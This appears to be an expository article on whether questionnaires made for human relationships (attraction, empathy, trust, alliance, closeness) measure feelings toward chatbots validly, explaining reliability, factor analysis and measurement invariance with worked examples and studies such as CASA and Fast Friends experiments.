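# Empathy, attraction, similarity and trust toward chatbots: whether measures made for people carry over

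## Feelings toward chatbots and the questionnaires that measure them

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce replies from very large amounts of text. People now talk to them about personal problems such as loneliness and family quarrels, as well as practical tasks such as spreadsheets. Some come to like the chatbot, trust it, or miss it when they lose access. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study how strong these feelings are and what effects they have, mostly by using questionnaires, few of which were originally designed for chatbots.

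In 1974 the communication researchers McCroskey and McCain published a questionnaire on interpersonal attraction, for which 215 undergraduates had each picked a classmate they knew and marked how far they agreed with thirty statements about that classmate. The statement that tracked social attraction, the wish for someone's company, most closely was "I think he (she) could be a friend of mine." In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) gave their participants the sentence "I think B could be a friend of mine", where B was a chatbot. A later version of the 1974 questionnaire, *Measures of Interpersonal Attraction*, uses the television host David Letterman as its sample target, with an instruction to put any other person's name in his place. The sentence still makes sense with a chatbot's name, but it is less clear that agreeing with it means what it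 meant about a classmate.

### Constructs, items and scores

Social attraction is a construct: a psychological quality that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers or behaviour. Trust, empathy and loneliness are constructs too. An item is a single statement or question that a respondent rates, and a scale is a set of items that its makers intend as a measure of one construct. (Researchers also use the word "scale" for the row of answer options running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which can confuse a newcomer.)

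The social attraction scale has six items, which respondents answer from 1 to 5. Three are favourable and three are unfavourable, such as "He (she) just wouldn't fit into my circle of friends". Before adding up the answers, the researcher reverses the unfavourable ones, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. Suppose a user rates a chatbot 4, 5 and 5 on the favourable items and 2, 3 and 2 on the others. The reversed answers are 4, 3 and 4, and the total is 25 on a range from 6 to 30. A student rating a classmate could easily reach the same total for different reasons. For example, one of the unfavourable items concerns how difficult it would be to meet and talk with the person, and a user may disagree with it simply because the chatbot is available at any hour, which has little to do with liking.

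Scores of this kind are self-reports. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that this is a limitation because the method assumes people answer accurately and truthfully. In their four-week trial, 981 people talked daily to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In addition to using questionnaires, the researchers estimated how long each participant spent chatting and automatically classified the messages for signs such as a user seeking support. Records like these show what people did but not why. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, but the instructions required at least five, so much of that time probably reflects the instructions rather than a particular wish for company.

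### Assistants and companions

Chatbots come in two broad types. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, help people find information, draft text and get work done. Companion chatbots are made to keep people company. Users of Replika, one of the best known, give their chatbot a name and an appearance and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner.

Labels such as "assistant" and "companion" describe how companies market chatbots better than how people use them. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found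 that only about 12 percent had first sought one for companionship. Curiosity about the technology and amusement were more common reasons.

This complicates comparisons of scores between "companion users" and "assistant users", because the first group will include people who want recipes and the second will include people who confide in the assistant every night. The topic of conversation doesn't determine how attached someone becomes, either. Fang and colleagues assigned some participants to personal topics, some to impersonal ones and some to whatever they liked. Emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable, rose more steeply with daily use among those on impersonal topics than among those who chose freely.

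### Two directions of feeling

Studies of empathy and chatbots often use the same word for two different things. State empathy is a person's momentary sharing and understanding of another's feelings, which with chatbots means the user's empathy toward the chatbot. Perceived AI empathy is the user's impression that the chatbot understands or shares the user's feelings. Either can occur without the other. A user may feel sorry for a character that a companion chatbot plays without thinking that the character has noticed them, or may feel thoroughly understood by an assistant while feeling nothing for it.

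Fang and colleagues measured empathy in both directions, and each was associated with a different outcome. Participants who reported sharing the chatbot's emotions were slightly less lonely after four weeks than their starting scores predicted. Those who thought the chatbot caught and shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it. The researchers treat both effects as hypotheses for later trials, since participants were not assigned to feel one way or the other. Their discussion, however, reverses the direction of the loneliness result, describing it as users feeling that the chatbot experiences the same emotions as they do. Anyone who reads only that passage will conclude that the same belief accompanies both less loneliness and more dependence, but the loneliness result came from a scale about the user's own empathy.

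This mistake is easy to make, partly because the affective part of the researchers' scale covers the degree to which the user both perceives emotions from the AI and experiences them. Only experiencing them is a feeling of the user's, since perceiving them is a judgement about the chatbot. Nobody needs to separate the two with a grieving friend, because the friend's grief is not in question.

A single questionnaire can also mix the directions. Along with the statement about friendship, Rehani and colleagues included "B showed a genuine concern for A's well-being." Their participants had read a conversation between B, the chatbot, and A, a human user, without talking to the chatbot themselves. The friendship item therefore recorded how much a reader liked B, and the concern item recorded how the reader thought B treated A. Neither item measures what A felt.

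Opinion polls also cover both people's feelings toward AI and their beliefs about its feelings toward them. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 36 percent agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 36 percent, not necessarily the same people, agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does". That person could honestly have answered the question about caring either way, depending on whether they took it to be about the chatbot or the impression it gives.

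Both directions rest on a more general belief about what sort of thing a chatbot is. Anthropomorphism means ascribing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Researchers measure it in very different ways. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) uses a single question, which asks whether the chatbot comes across as more human or more machine-like on a seven-point scale. The scale in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) has seven statements, including "The agent has free will" and "The agent has consciousness". A user who finds the chatbot's conversation very natural but is sure that it has no mind would score high on the single question and at the bottom of the seven-statement scale, so the two measures can give different results without either being wrong.

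Manoli and colleagues interviewed people who had formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. The interviewees found the two hard to reconcile. A high score on a measure of feelings toward a chatbot is therefore not evidence that the user believes the chatbot feels anything back.

### Where the scales came from

Only some of these scales were made for human relationships, though a common worry about using them on chatbots assumes they all were. The state empathy scale comes from health communication, where researchers wanted to know what viewers of public health films shared with the characters. The attraction scale was first used for acquaintances, but within a few years researchers had applied it to comedians and student newscasters whom respondents saw only on a screen. One common trust scale, which Fang and colleagues adapted,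 goes back to Johnson and Grayson's *Cognitive and Affective Trust in Service Relationships* (2005), which drew on answers from 349 customers of a British firm of financial advisers. Some trust items have never been about people. The statement "I can trust the chatbot" in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) belongs to a short scale for trust in automation.

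Scales differ in how closely their original subjects resemble a chatbot. A chatbot answers its user, but a film character cannot answer a viewer. A financial adviser gives advice for money, rather like a commercial chatbot, but also has a professional reputation to lose. A classmate can turn down a friendship, and that possibility gives the statement about friendship some of its meaning. Evidence that one scale works for chatbots is therefore little evidence that the others do.

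### How many people turn to chatbots for company

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, carried out in February 2026. About half of the adults used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42 percent used them to find information, 10 percent for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. Younger adults turn to chatbots for support more often, with one in five of those under 30 getting emotional support from them, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

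Three months later, an Elon University poll found a much larger number, counting 27 percent of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from the definition, which included anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, and two thirds of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves. Only 20 percent of the group, or about 5 percent of internet-using adults, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 32 percent, or about 9 percent of internet-using adults, had discussed their feelings with one. The 5 and 9 percent are close to Pew's 4 and 10 percent, although the questions and populations differed slightly.

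Within Elon's broad group, 31 percent considered the chatbot a friend, 53 percent did not, and 15 percent said it was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 percent expected to miss it a lot and 36 percent not at all. So even among people who use chatbots socially, only a minority have strong feelings toward them. Such feelings are still not rare, since 4 percent of American adults is roughly ten million people.

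### What depends on the scores

Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) describes a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 39 percent of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19 percent thought the reverse. These opinions do not show what happens to users, and researchers who study that rely heavily on the borrowed scales. For example, Fang and colleagues conclude that people who saw the chatbot as a friend ended the trial more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but they measured seeing it as a friend by a high score on the 1974 attraction scale.

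Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 people, who answered the same empathy and attraction scales twice, once about their chatbot and once about a person close to them. People who reported more empathy toward the close person tended to be less lonely (a correlation of −0.38, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), but those who reported more empathy toward the chatbot tended to be slightly lonelier (0.13). Social attraction showed the same reversal, with correlations of −0.20 for the person and 0.17 for the chatbot. The chatbot correlations are weak, and empathy toward the chatbot accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in loneliness.

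If the scales measure the same thing in both cases, the reversal shows that closeness to a chatbot correlates with different things than closeness to a friend does, perhaps because lonely people seek out chatbots or because chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with friends. If the scales measure something else once "the chatbot" replaces a person, the survey compared two different feelings under the same name, and the reversal shows nothing about whether chatbots can stand in for friends. The correlations are consistent with both readings. Deciding between them requires evidence about whether the scales work for chatbots as they do for the people, advisers and film characters they were first used with.

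## What it means for a measure to transfer

A scale transfers to chatbots if it works for them as it does for the classmates, advisers or film characters its makers had in mind. A scale can work in one respect and fail in another, so the question divides into four tests:

1. The items make sense when they are about a chatbot.
2. The answers group into the same factors. In other words, items that went together for the original target still go together.
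3. Equal scores mean equal levels of the construct, whichever target the respondent was rating.
4. The scores relate to other things, such as behaviour or other scales, as they do for the original target.

All four bear on construct validity, which *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) describes as how well an instrument captures the theoretical abstraction it is supposed to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, rather than of the questionnaire itself. The attraction scale may be valid for finding out which classmates a student likes best but not for showing that a user likes a chatbot more than a colleague. Messick also named two main ways validity fails. A test can leave out part of the construct,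 or its scores can depend on something other than the construct. Rewording a scale for chatbots can cause either problem.

### Rewording the items

Researchers usually adapt a scale by changing one noun. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (Luo, 2022) describes this practice in research on online therapy programs. Working alliance is the bond between a patient and a therapist, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. In most studies, researchers had measured it with a twelve-item questionnaire, changing "clinician" to "program", which produced the item "the program seems bored or impatient with me." A patient can strongly disagree because software does not get bored, but the researcher will count that answer as a sign of a good relationship.

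Scales for romantic love have had the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, point to earlier studies that replaced "partner" with "AI" and so asked people about visiting each other's homes and giving or receiving gifts. Li and colleagues wrote new items instead. Luo kept only the four items that experts and users in earlier research had judged relevant to online programs, among them "I feel friendly toward the program". This removes the items that make no sense for a program, but it also removes the item about boredom. Patients who sense that their therapist is tired of them have a poor alliance, and none of the four remaining items would detect that.

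One study of trust, described in a later section, let respondents mark an item as "not applicable" instead of forcing an answer. But an item can read well and still not measure anything meaningful in its new context. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes this argument about questionnaires that researchers give to language models themselves. Drawing on the literature on adapting tests, it requires evidence that the construct is meaningful in a new context, and smooth rewording does not count as evidence. The problem is less serious for items about users' feelings than for items about friendship, because users can obviously like or miss a chatbot.

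### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Researchers who reword a scale often defend it with a single number, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha measures reliability, which is how consistently the items of a scale give the same answer. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, alpha is high. In its standardised form, which treats the answers to every item as equally spread out, the formula is:

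alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. For five items with an average correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so alpha is about 0.83. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.7 as acceptable. More items can make up for weaker correlations, so twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.2 also give an alpha of about 0.83.

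*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. The rule can be stronger for transfer, because a high alpha does not show that a measure passes any of the four tests.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items make sense for a chatbot. If some users read odd statements about a chatbot figuratively and others read them literally, the first group will agree with most of them and the second with few. The items will then correlate well, but only because they all reflect how willing users are to read them figuratively. Alpha also doesn't show that the items form one group. If ten items fall into two sets of five, and items correlate at 0.7 within a set and not at all between sets, the average correlation is 0.31 and alpha is 0.82, even though the scale measures two unrelated things.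 Nor does alpha show that equal scores mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a person. If every user adds one point to every answer simply because the target is a chatbot, the correlations stay the same, and so does alpha. Alpha is calculated only from answers to the scale's own items, so it can't show how the scale relates to anything else.

Researchers have nevertheless relied on scales with little evidence beyond reliability. A well-known example is the Godspeed questionnaire, which covers how humanlike, likeable and intelligent a robot seems. The 2009 paper that introduced it reported reliability but no tests of factor structure or validity, according to *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction.

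### Grouping the answers into factors

Factor analysis estimates how many different things a set of items measures. Suppose 300 people rate a chatbot on twelve statements. People who say it would be pleasant to chat with may also say that it could be a friend, while their answers about whether it gets work done may be unrelated to either. The method looks for a small number of unseen quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern of correlations. It also gives each item a loading, a number for how strongly the item is related to a factor. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher derives the groups of items from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong together and checks how closely the correlations implied by that grouping match the observed ones. In both, the researcher names the factors by reading the items and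 deciding what they seem to share.

A scale fails the factor test if its items group into different factors for chatbots than for people. For example, social and task attraction are separate factors in ratings of acquaintances but can merge in ratings of chatbots. Passing the test can mean less than it seems to, as the love scale shows. Li and colleagues started from a theory with six styles of love, including passionate, practical and possessive love. They gave 51 new items to 383 Chinese adults, set the analysis to extract six factors, and kept the four best items for each. The same six factors then fitted the answers of a second sample of 311 people well.

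The love styles kept their old names, but their content had changed. After pilot studies, the researchers had already redefined passionate love toward an AI as the wish for an attractive-looking partner and dropped excitement from the definition. Practical love, which between people concerns things like family background and education, became a matter of how much help the AI can give. For possessive love, the analysis kept only items on possessiveness and none on being unable to concentrate because of love. Li and colleagues say that the different items rule out direct comparison with scores for human partners. Across the three samples, 341 of 899 people reported ever having had a romantic relationship with an AI, and the rest answered about an imagined one, which the original human scale had also allowed. The six factors may therefore describe how people imagine loving an AI as much as how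 they experience it.

### Equal scores and equal feelings

Even a scale whose items make sense and fall into the right groups can mislead when someone compares two kinds of target. A simple model shows how. For each item:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct is the level of feeling the researcher wants to measure, such as how much the user likes the target. The loading is how far the answer rises when the feeling rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer a respondent would give if the feeling were zero, and it reflects everything that raises or lowers answers regardless of the feeling. Error is the part of the answer that these don't explain, such as the effect of a slip or a passing mood.

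Suppose the loading is 0.8 for both a person and a chatbot, but the intercept is 1.0 for the person and 1.8 for the chatbot. Ignoring error, a user who likes a colleague at level 3.0 gives a score of 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.4. The same user likes a chatbot at level 2.5 and gives it 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.8. The chatbot scores 0.4 higher although the user likes it less. A real scale could easily produce such a gap, for instance through the attraction item on how difficult it would be to meet and talk with someone.

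*Measurement Invariance/Equivalence*, a textbook chapter, defines measurement invariance as people from different groups who stand at the same level on the factor giving the same answer to an item on average. Researchers are cautious about invariance even when a change looks trivial. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* checked it for a tobacco dependence questionnaire that had only moved from paper to a web page.

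The standard check fits the same factor model to both groups and makes it stricter in three steps. Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds that the loadings are equal, so that one more unit of liking raises the answer by the same amount for a person and for a chatbot. Scalar invariance adds that the intercepts are equal. If the model fits noticeably worse after a step, the property added in that step does not hold. In the example above, the loadings match but the intercepts differ, so metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails.

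Scalar invariance, which requires item intercepts to be equal across groups, is often the step that fails. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) gave 901 people a scale on how understandable a robot's behaviour is, in English, German or Italian. It accepted equal factors and equal loadings across the three languages, but requiring equal intercepts made the fit clearly worse. An Italian and a German who found the robot equally transparent could therefore be expected to score it differently. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) had the same problem when comparing how threatening people found AI in different areas of application. It let the intercept of one item vary and kept the others equal, a compromise known as partial scalar invariance. This is reasonable when one item's intercept differs, but much less so when half of them do.

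The statistical test also has a limit that is important for chatbots. It detects a shifted intercept only when one item is out of line with the rest, so it misses a shift that all the items share. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept that is 0.8 higher for chatbots. The answers then look exactly as they would if users liked chatbots one full unit more, and a chatbot that the user likes at 2.5 appears to stand at 3.5. The model with equal intercepts fits perfectly even though it is wrong. Only evidence from outside the scale, such as what users do when they are free to choose between the chatbot and the colleague, could expose the error.

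### How often researchers have run the test

Outside research on trust, tests of invariance between human and AI targets on the same social scale seem to be very rare. Researchers usually test whether different groups of users answer alike. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* reports all three steps of invariance testing for a five-item scale, with data from 5,855 Chinese adolescents. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* does the same for gender, age and daily use of chatbots. Such results justify comparing heavy with light users, for example, but not chatbots with people, because the target is a chatbot throughout.

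Luo's trial comes closest. For seven weeks, 145 adults with mild anxiety, stress or depressive symptoms used an online self-help program. Of these, 57 used it alone, 44 also received text messages from a clinician, and 44 received video messages. The four alliance items passed the scalar step across the groups in the first week. They passed less convincingly in the last week, when one index of misfit was 0.10, above Luo's limit of 0.08. With groups this small, the test could miss modest differences in intercepts. All three groups also rated "the program", whether or not they received a clinician's messages, and Luo cautions that alliance with a program may differ from alliance with a clinician alone.

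Scores that passed the scalar step did not relate to recovery in the same way across the three groups. In the video group, people with a stronger alliance at the start had less depression and less trouble functioning a month after treatment. The other two groups showed no such link, except one with worry among people who used the program alone, and that link had disappeared a month later. The scores therefore seem comparable across groups but related differently to other measures. But a link that is statistically significant in one small group and not in two others is weak evidence that the groups differ.

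The test of relations is also the hardest of the four to interpret, as the reversed correlations with loneliness in the survey by Liu and colleagues show. If a scale had to reproduce every correlation found for people to count as transferring, nobody could discover that chatbots affect people differently than friends do, because each difference would count as a fault in the scale. It seems better to require only the relations that are part of the construct's meaning. For example, people who like a chatbot should choose to talk to it when they don't have to. Loneliness is not part of what liking means, so a different correlation with loneliness may be a finding about chatbots.

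Researchers seldom have that kind of behaviour to check a measure against. Li and colleagues found, as they had expected, that most of the love styles they measured were associated with trust in AI, acceptance of AI, dependence on it and willingness to have an AI lover. The same people answered all of these questions in one questionnaire, so general enthusiasm for AI might explain part of the association.

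Evidence is also missing on whether measures made for chatbots carry over to people. Rehani and colleagues developed their sycophancy scale only on conversations with language models, and they leave open whether it is valid for human flatterers, since people may perceive humans and AI differently.

### If the feeling is the user's own

There is a serious argument that we have little reason to worry about whether these measures transfer, because liking, state empathy and attachment are states of the user. Someone afraid of a shadow is as afraid as someone afraid of a dog, and nobody would validate a fear questionnaire separately for shadows. On this view, it does not matter what a chatbot is. The same user reports the same kind of inner state, with the same vocabulary and the same five answer options, so the scale works as long as the report is honest.

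Banks makes part of this argument, holding that exchanges between a person and a machine are real and social, and that only one partner is synthetic. A measure of companionship should therefore capture what users experience without assuming that companionship with a machine works as it does between people. Banks drew the items partly from users' own discussions in public forums and began each one with "My connection with" and the companion's name. The answers of 467 people who talked to AI socially fell into two factors. One of them, which Banks calls connective coordination, has no obvious equivalent in the 1974 attraction scale.

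The argument is right about the feeling, but a scale records answers, and people choose an answer by comparing the feeling with something. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran a pilot study and six further studies, with 3,341 people in all, on emotional support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People expected less empathy from AI than from humans. After real conversations, they were more likely to feel that the AI had exceeded their expectations, and this made its support seem more effective. These ratings concern the AI's empathy, but the same thing could easily happen with ratings of liking. A user who finds a chatbot good company "for a program" may give it a 4 but give only a 3 to a person whose company was just as good, which would mean a higher intercept for the chatbot.

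The bias can also lower scores. Raveendhran and Foulk cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people reported feeling less heard by the same response when they learned it came from AI. They may really have felt less heard, or they may have become stricter about what counts as being heard, and the scores don't show which.

The comparison with fear also depends on the wording of the items. "I was frightened" describes only the speaker's state, but "I think B could be a friend of mine" is also about B, and someone very fond of a chatbot might reject it on principle. So the argument holds best for items that are only about the user, and for researchers who, like Banks, want to describe companionship with machines in its own right. It does not justify comparing a chatbot's score with a score for a friend.

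### Which comparisons need which test

Comparing one chatbot with another requires the least of a measure. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* had 1,000 people talk to assistants that either shared or opposed their opinions and compared the ratings. Nobody in the experiment rated a person, so a different intercept for people would not affect the comparison. In the worked example, two chatbots that users like at 2.5 and 3.0 score 3.8 and 4.2. Two people liked at those levels would also score 0.4 apart. The items must still make sense and measure the construct, and the intercepts must be equal across the versions of the chatbot. A workshop page, *Measurement Invariance*, calls a failure of this kind a "bias in the ruler itself". For example, longer and chattier replies could raise agreement with an item about ease of conversation without anyone liking the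 chatbot more.

A study of correlations among chatbot users also does not need its scale to work the same way for chatbots as for people. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted a scale written for Facebook to measure how intensely 1,131 users engaged with Character.AI, a platform for chatbots with invented personalities. Their results depend on whether the reworded items capture intensity of use, not on how anyone would have answered them about a friend.

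Comparing a correlation for people with one for chatbots requires the same factors and similar loadings but not the same intercepts, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A general tendency to rate chatbots generously or harshly therefore could not have produced the reversal that Liu and colleagues found. If the scale caused the reversal, its items must have measured something different when they were about a chatbot.

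Researchers often compare average scores between people and chatbots, which requires scalar invariance. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), participants rated human partners as the most cooperative, followed by a program that followed fixed rules, then one that had learned by trial and error. The researchers had predicted this order and took it as a sign that their scales work. The order probably reflects real differences between the partners, but people who are reluctant to call any machine cooperative would also have put the humans first.

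A different study design can sometimes remove the problem. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people exchanged messages with a partner whose replies came from either humans or a language model. When participants were told the partner was human, the AI's replies produced more closeness than the human ones in emotionally engaging conversations. Everyone in that comparison believed they were rating a person, so they were using the closeness measure on the kind of target it was made for. Telling participants that the partner was an AI lowered closeness scores, but the label may have shifted the intercept, changing how people answered as well as how close they felt.

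Cut-off scores are the hardest to transfer, because the judgement about what a particular number means has to transfer too. *Evaluating the therapeutic alliance with a free-text CBT conversational agent (Wysa)* followed 1,205 users of a mental health chatbot who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, using a standard alliance questionnaire on which a score of 3.45 or more counts as high. With the intercepts and loadings of the worked example, a bond would have to reach level 3.1 with a human therapist to meet that cut-off, but only 2.1 with a chatbot. The cut-off must also pass the test of relations, since calling a score "high" is useful only if patients above the cut-off do better in treatment than patients below it.

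## Do people respond to machines as they respond to people?

The main reason to expect questionnaires about people to work for chatbots is a series of experiments that the communication researchers Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues began in the 1990s. They repeated established experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. Lombard and Xu describe one of these studies in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021). Participants thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects. Nass called the approach "computers are social actors" (CASA). If people apply the same social habits to computers as to each other, they may also like, trust and miss computers in the same way they do people, and a scale made for people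 should then work for computers.

### Politeness to a computer

Out of politeness, people tend to give kinder answers about someone's performance when that person asks than when a third party does. The best-known of these experiments tested whether people would also give kinder answers to a computer that asked about its own performance.

Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test. It displayed a score of eight correct, whatever they had answered, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including "friendly", "competent" and "fun". Some used the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical one in the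 next room.

In the original study, published in 1994, people who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and people who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. Which computer they used for the rating accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in ratings. This is a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only ten people. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, as the researchers had predicted, because they reasoned that people telling polite white lies vary less than people giving honest opinions.

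The program did little to suggest a person. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 30 people each, one using text and the other a voice. Politeness toward the unseen programmer wouldn't explain the result, because both computers had the same programmer.

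In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explain such results by arguing that people apply social rules "mindlessly". A cue such as language or turn-taking triggers a habit before people consider whether a computer deserves politeness. Reeves and Nass argued that people never evolved a separate way of reacting to machines that behave socially, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures did so. They distinguished this automatic response from anthropomorphism, which they took to be conscious and effortful.

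### The effect thirty years on

Reeves and Nass argued that everyone responds this way, so age and experience with computers should not weaken the response. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 by repeating the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, using an ordinary desktop computer and the original script. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, with similar variation. The study was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized difference, so it is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it cannot rule out a small one.

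Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s even regular users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, and a computer that taught and assessed them was new. Heyselaar also mentions that people may now assume all computers are connected, so the participants were polite on both machines. The averages fit this second explanation, since both groups rated the computer about as favourably as the polite group had in 1994. But ratings from different countries and decades are hard to compare, and nobody asked the participants what they assumed.

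The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but found one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The researchers think familiarity is the likely cause. Familiarity here might mean having grown up with devices that give social cues. It can't simply mean years of use, because most people in their forties have used desktop computers longer than people in their twenties have.

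Lombard and Xu argue that social responses depend on the kind of cue as well as the number of cues, and on the person and the situation. They say that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape can each produce a social response on its own. They class language as a weaker cue because its effect depends on style, with warm, informal wording working better than cold, formal wording. A chatbot that only writes text therefore lacks all the strongest cues, although Lombard and Xu think that being responsive should also be enough to trigger a social response.

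More recent papers disagree about what this implies for language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the effect will hold, because language models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes the view that people gradually learn habits specific to machines, which replace the ones they learned with people. If that is right, a scale that worked for chatbots when they were new could stop working as users gain experience.

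*One size fits all?* studied how people treat robots with a task borrowed from research on people. The task measures social mindfulness, meaning whether people make choices that leave others a choice too. Participants did not treat robots as considerately as they treat people, even after the study adapted the situation and materials. The task may not measure considerateness toward robots, or it may work well and people may care less about leaving a robot a choice.

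### Comparing a machine with a person

The politeness experiment compared two computers, so it could show that people apply a social rule to a computer, but not that they apply it as strongly as they would to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, point out that many CASA studies had no human comparison group, and that studies with one usually found weaker responses to the computer than to the person.

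Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss by text which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. Everyone's partner was a program drawing on the same prepared replies, but some students thought theirs was a student next door. They wrote about 35 words per comment, against 28 for those who thought they were talking to a program. They also made over four times as many statements that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, questions to the partner and personal disclosures (11.9 on average, against 2.8). But the two groups judged their partner equally expert, so a questionnaire on competence alone would have missed the difference.

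Aharoni and Fridlund found a similar split. They interviewed 40 students for a mock job using the same recorded, distorted voice, but told half that the interviewer was a person and half that it was a computer. Students who were told it was a person smiled more and filled more silences, but the two groups' ratings of the interviewer did not differ reliably. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings. Still, the result is a reason not to treat similar questionnaire scores as proof that people responded similarly.

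### Closeness to a language model

Kleinert and colleagues had a language model and people do the same friendship exercise. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses for both experiments, which were double-blind. The 492 participants were university students aged 18 to 35, and each expected a partner of the same gender.

The exercise was a written version of the Fast Friends procedure, which makes strangers feel close by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Some participants answered eight small-talk questions and others eight "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. After answering each question, they read their partner's answer to the same question.

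The researchers had all the answers beforehand, so no partner reacted to what a participant wrote. The human answers came from six students, whom the researchers picked at random from 20 who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, a Google model, which generated six fictional students and their answers in February 2024. Pauses of a few seconds made the exchange seem live.

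Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, one circle for each of them. More overlap between the circles meant more closeness. A longer questionnaire on closeness gave similar results.

In the first experiment, with 322 people, the researchers told everyone that their partner was human. They expected human answers to produce more closeness, especially in deep talk. The first two rows below show average scores from this experiment. The third row covers the second experiment and is calculated from the overall averages that Kleinert and colleagues report.

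| Conversation | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, partner labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

In deep talk, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human answers, by 0.63 points or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The effect is modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in closeness, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.028). In small talk the human answers scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). There is stronger evidence that the difference between AI and human answers depended on the type of conversation (p = 0.005) than that the AI did better in deep talk.

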